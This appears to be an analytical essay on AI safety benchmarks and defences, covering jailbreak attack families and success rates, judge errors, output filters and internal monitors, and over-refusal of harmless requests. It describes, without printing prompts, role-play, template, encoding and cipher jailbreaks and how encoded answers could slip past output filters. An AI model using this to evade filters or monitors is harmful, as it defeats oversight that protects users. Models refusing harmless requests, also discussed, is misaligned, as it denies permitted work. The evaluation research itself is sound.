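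According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the consortium's safety and security benchmarks contain 59,624 test prompts but only 477 test images.

### Version 1.0 and the resilience gap

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) leaves out images, but its text results show how much a safety score depends on the choice of requests, attacks and judge.

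The main measure in both versions is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

This is the net difference between attack and baseline under another name.

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They applied 12 attacks but reported results for 11 because the judge could not properly handle responses to the other. The table gives the average share of responses that the judge labeled unsafe.

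| Hazard | Resilience gap (points) | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
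| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All hazards | 7.57 | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Without an attack, responses about violent crime looked much safer than responses about suicide and self-harm, but under attack the two categories had almost the same rate of harmful responses. A dataset with only plain requests would not have shown this, even if it covered all 11 hazards.

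The measured success rate also depended on the choice of attacks. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time on average, while encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to the wording had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. A tester who used only the weaker attacks would have found rates less than four percentage points above the 11.08% baseline.

The baseline partly reflects how the researchers picked the requests. They ran about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept those that drew at least two unsafe responses. They ranked these by the number of safe responses, kept the top 75 for each hazard, and had two people choose 24 that were clear and easy to transform. A request that drew exactly two unsafe responses had an unsafe rate of 2 in 12, or 17%. The procedure suits a test of attacks because it favours requests that models usually refuse but sometimes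 answer, but it does not give a representative unsafe rate for violent crime or any other hazard.

Each model also received only 24 plain requests per hazard. Even if a model gave no unsafe responses to them, the 95% upper bound on its unsafe response rate for that hazard would be about 12%. The 1.56% for violent crime corresponds to three unsafe responses out of 192 from all eight models. Applying 11 attacks to each request produces many more responses but doesn't broaden the range of harmful requests tested.

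### When the judge's errors do not fit the results

In a check against human labels, the version 1.0 judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, accepting more false alarms, and they warn against treating the results as precise.

The problem goes further than imprecision. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, even if none were unsafe. But the judge flagged only 18.65% under attack. Using the error rates to correct this figure gives

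(0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ −0.42

or minus 42%, which is impossible. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in the check. One possible reason is that the check used 859 responses to attacks on only 15 requests, and may have contained more borderline answers. Whatever the reason, readers cannot use the published error rates to correct the published results.

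The human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict, but only one person labelled the rest.

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, whereas Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. MLCommons had found no such case among the 39 systems in the version 0.5 text test. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered requests, or that the judge may have failed to understand the responses. The models may also have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused because of it, regardless of what was being requested.

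### What a model learns from an incomplete dataset

A model that refuses anything resembling a known jailbreak will score well on a test of known jailbreaks. But it may also refuse harmless requests written in the same form, and it may still answer a harmful request written in a new form.

If a safety dataset has gaps, training can teach a model to react to particular words. Training reinforces the use of any feature that separates the examples that call for refusal from the others. If nearly all the harmful examples contain certain words and few harmless ones do, a model can reach a low training error by reacting to those words.

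Suppose a cue appears in 90% of the harmful requests in a dataset and 5% of the harmless ones. A model that refuses every request containing the cue will refuse 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and it will get similar results on new examples from the same dataset. In another dataset, the cue might appear in 30% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. The same model would then refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

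*Safety Mirage* (2025) reports this kind of failure in vision-language models. Biases in the training data had linked superficial text patterns with the safety labels. After training, changing one word was enough to get past a model's refusals, and the models also rejected harmless questions. The paper proposes machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from the model without relying on examples labelled safe or unsafe. In the paper's experiments, this made the models harder to jailbreak and reduced needless refusals, while preserving their performance on ordinary questions about images. But unlearning still needs examples of the knowledge to remove, so an incomplete collection could leave some harmful knowledge in the model.

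Surface cues may help explain a result from Lee and colleagues, who found that safety training with images greatly reduced harmful answers but nearly tripled refusals of harmless requests. The training could also have made the model more cautious in general, so the result does not show that surface cues were the cause.

Researchers could measure the effect of a gap by leaving a whole category of harm or type of attack out of the training data and then testing the model on it. They would compare it with a second model trained on the same number of examples, including some from the missing category. A large difference would mean that refusal does not generalise to that category. An ordinary test split cannot measure this, because every category appears in both the training and test data.

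Hu and colleagues' tests on SafeBench and VLSBench come close to such an experiment, because the training data had no images. But the two test sets also differ in topic and wording, so the missing images may not explain the whole difference in results.

Maple and colleagues suggest that future tests could separate refusals caused by the form of a jailbreak from those caused by the hazard. Testers could put harmless questions into the same jailbreak forms. If a model answers a harmless question asked plainly but refuses it in jailbreak form, the form is causing the refusal. For images, the equivalent would be a harmless request written in a picture or encoded in a visual cipher. This would also show whether the model can read the request.

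### Filters that read the answer

An output filter is a classifier that checks a model's response before the user receives it. An attacker may hide a request in a picture, a cipher or an unusual language, but usually wants a readable answer. The filter can therefore detect harmful instructions in the answer without interpreting the request.

Azulay and colleagues tested a filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on responses to their visual cipher. The filter has about 600 million parameters, far fewer than the models it would protect. It flagged most of the responses that complied and few of the refusals. They attribute the misses partly to the filter and partly to their own judges' mistakes in deciding which responses complied.

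This is good evidence that a text filter can catch answers to a request it could not have read. But the test covered only one of their four attacks and left out partial answers and misunderstandings, which are harder to classify than clear compliance or refusal. The attacker also had no reason to evade a filter. A real attacker could request an encoded answer, and Maple and colleagues describe disguised responses as a common feature of jailbreaks. Their judge tries to decode such responses before scoring them, and a filter would have to do the same.

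Combined harm is a more basic problem. If a user shows a model a bottle of bleach and asks whether to drink it, the harmful answer may be just "Yes". A filter that reads only the response can't detect the harm, and even the question and answer together look harmless without the image. Xue and colleagues built their judge, FalconEye, to read the image as well. On their 1,800 hand-labelled test cases, it classified 94.2% of responses correctly, compared with 87.1% for Beaver-dam, an older judge that reads only text.

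Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model on which FalconEye is based, had access to the images but scored 80.0% before the extra training, lower than the text-only judge. The gain depended on the training data, and the test cases came from the same sources as that data. Adult content and unlicensed advice are rare in the Falcon dataset, so high average accuracy is weak evidence of how well FalconEye judges either.

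Only some gaps in a dataset therefore affect a filter. It needs examples of the harms themselves and of the forms that harmful answers take, but not of every image type or cipher that an attacker might use for a request.

The size of the benefit depends on whether the filter and the model have the same gaps. Suppose again that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of covered requests and 60% of uncovered ones. A filter that catches 95% of harmful answers of familiar kinds and 30% of unfamiliar ones would have these effects:

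| Requests | Harmful answers without a filter | Harmful answers that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by both datasets | 2% | 0.1% |
| Missing from the model's data only | 60% | 3% |
| Missing from both datasets | 60% | 42% |

A filter trained on different data could reduce the attacker's success rate from 60% to 3%. If the filter's developers used the same taxonomy and source datasets as the model's developers, the rate might fall only to 42%.

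Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeRI* that output filters act too late, since the model has already written the harmful answer, while ordinary safety training affects every answer, including those already safe. Their method monitors the model's internal state as it writes. When a small classifier predicts that the answer is about to become harmful, the system switches on extra weights trained to steer it back towards a safe one. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged.

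The switch takes effect one token after the classifier detects the risk, so the model would already have produced a harmful "Yes" at the start of an answer, though it could still correct itself in the next words. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that harm can emerge gradually, which makes it hard to mark where an answer becomes risky. All their training examples came from SPA-VL, so gaps in that dataset could affect both the classifier and the correction.

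### Which claims a published score can support

When developers release a new model, they often publish its safety results in a document usually called a system card. The conclusions a reader can draw from a score depend on what else the developer discloses.

| Claim | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| The model gave harmful answers to 2% of the test requests | The number of requests, the attempts per request and the judge |
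| An attack raised the rate by 10 points | Results for the same requests without the attack, including with a harmless picture |
| The new model did better than the previous one | Results for both with the same requests, attempts and judge, and the margins of error |
| The model refuses harmful requests that depend on an image | Results by harm category and image type, and evidence that the model understood the images |
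| The model is safe from image jailbreaks | No fixed dataset can support this claim |

Comparisons between versions of a model are often the most useful results, because the same gaps affect both scores, but a comparison still needs enough test cases. If harmful answers fall from 3% to 2% on 500 requests, the count drops from 15 to 10 and the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so the improvement could easily be chance. Developers may also have trained the newer model on cases like those in the test, which would improve its score more than its behaviour on requests the test doesn't cover.

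A text-only benchmark is even weaker evidence of safety for a model that accepts images. If 30% of the harmful requests a model receives depend on an image, the benchmark covers at most 70% of them. The model could then score perfectly and still respond harmfully to 30% of the harmful requests it receives.

Maple and colleagues publish their hazard list, scoring rules and error rates, but withhold the attacks and the altered requests to limit misuse and training on the test. They also withhold each model's results by hazard, because they cannot yet attach reliable margins of error. Authorised auditors can examine the full records and check for missing kinds of request that a reader of the public report could not identify.
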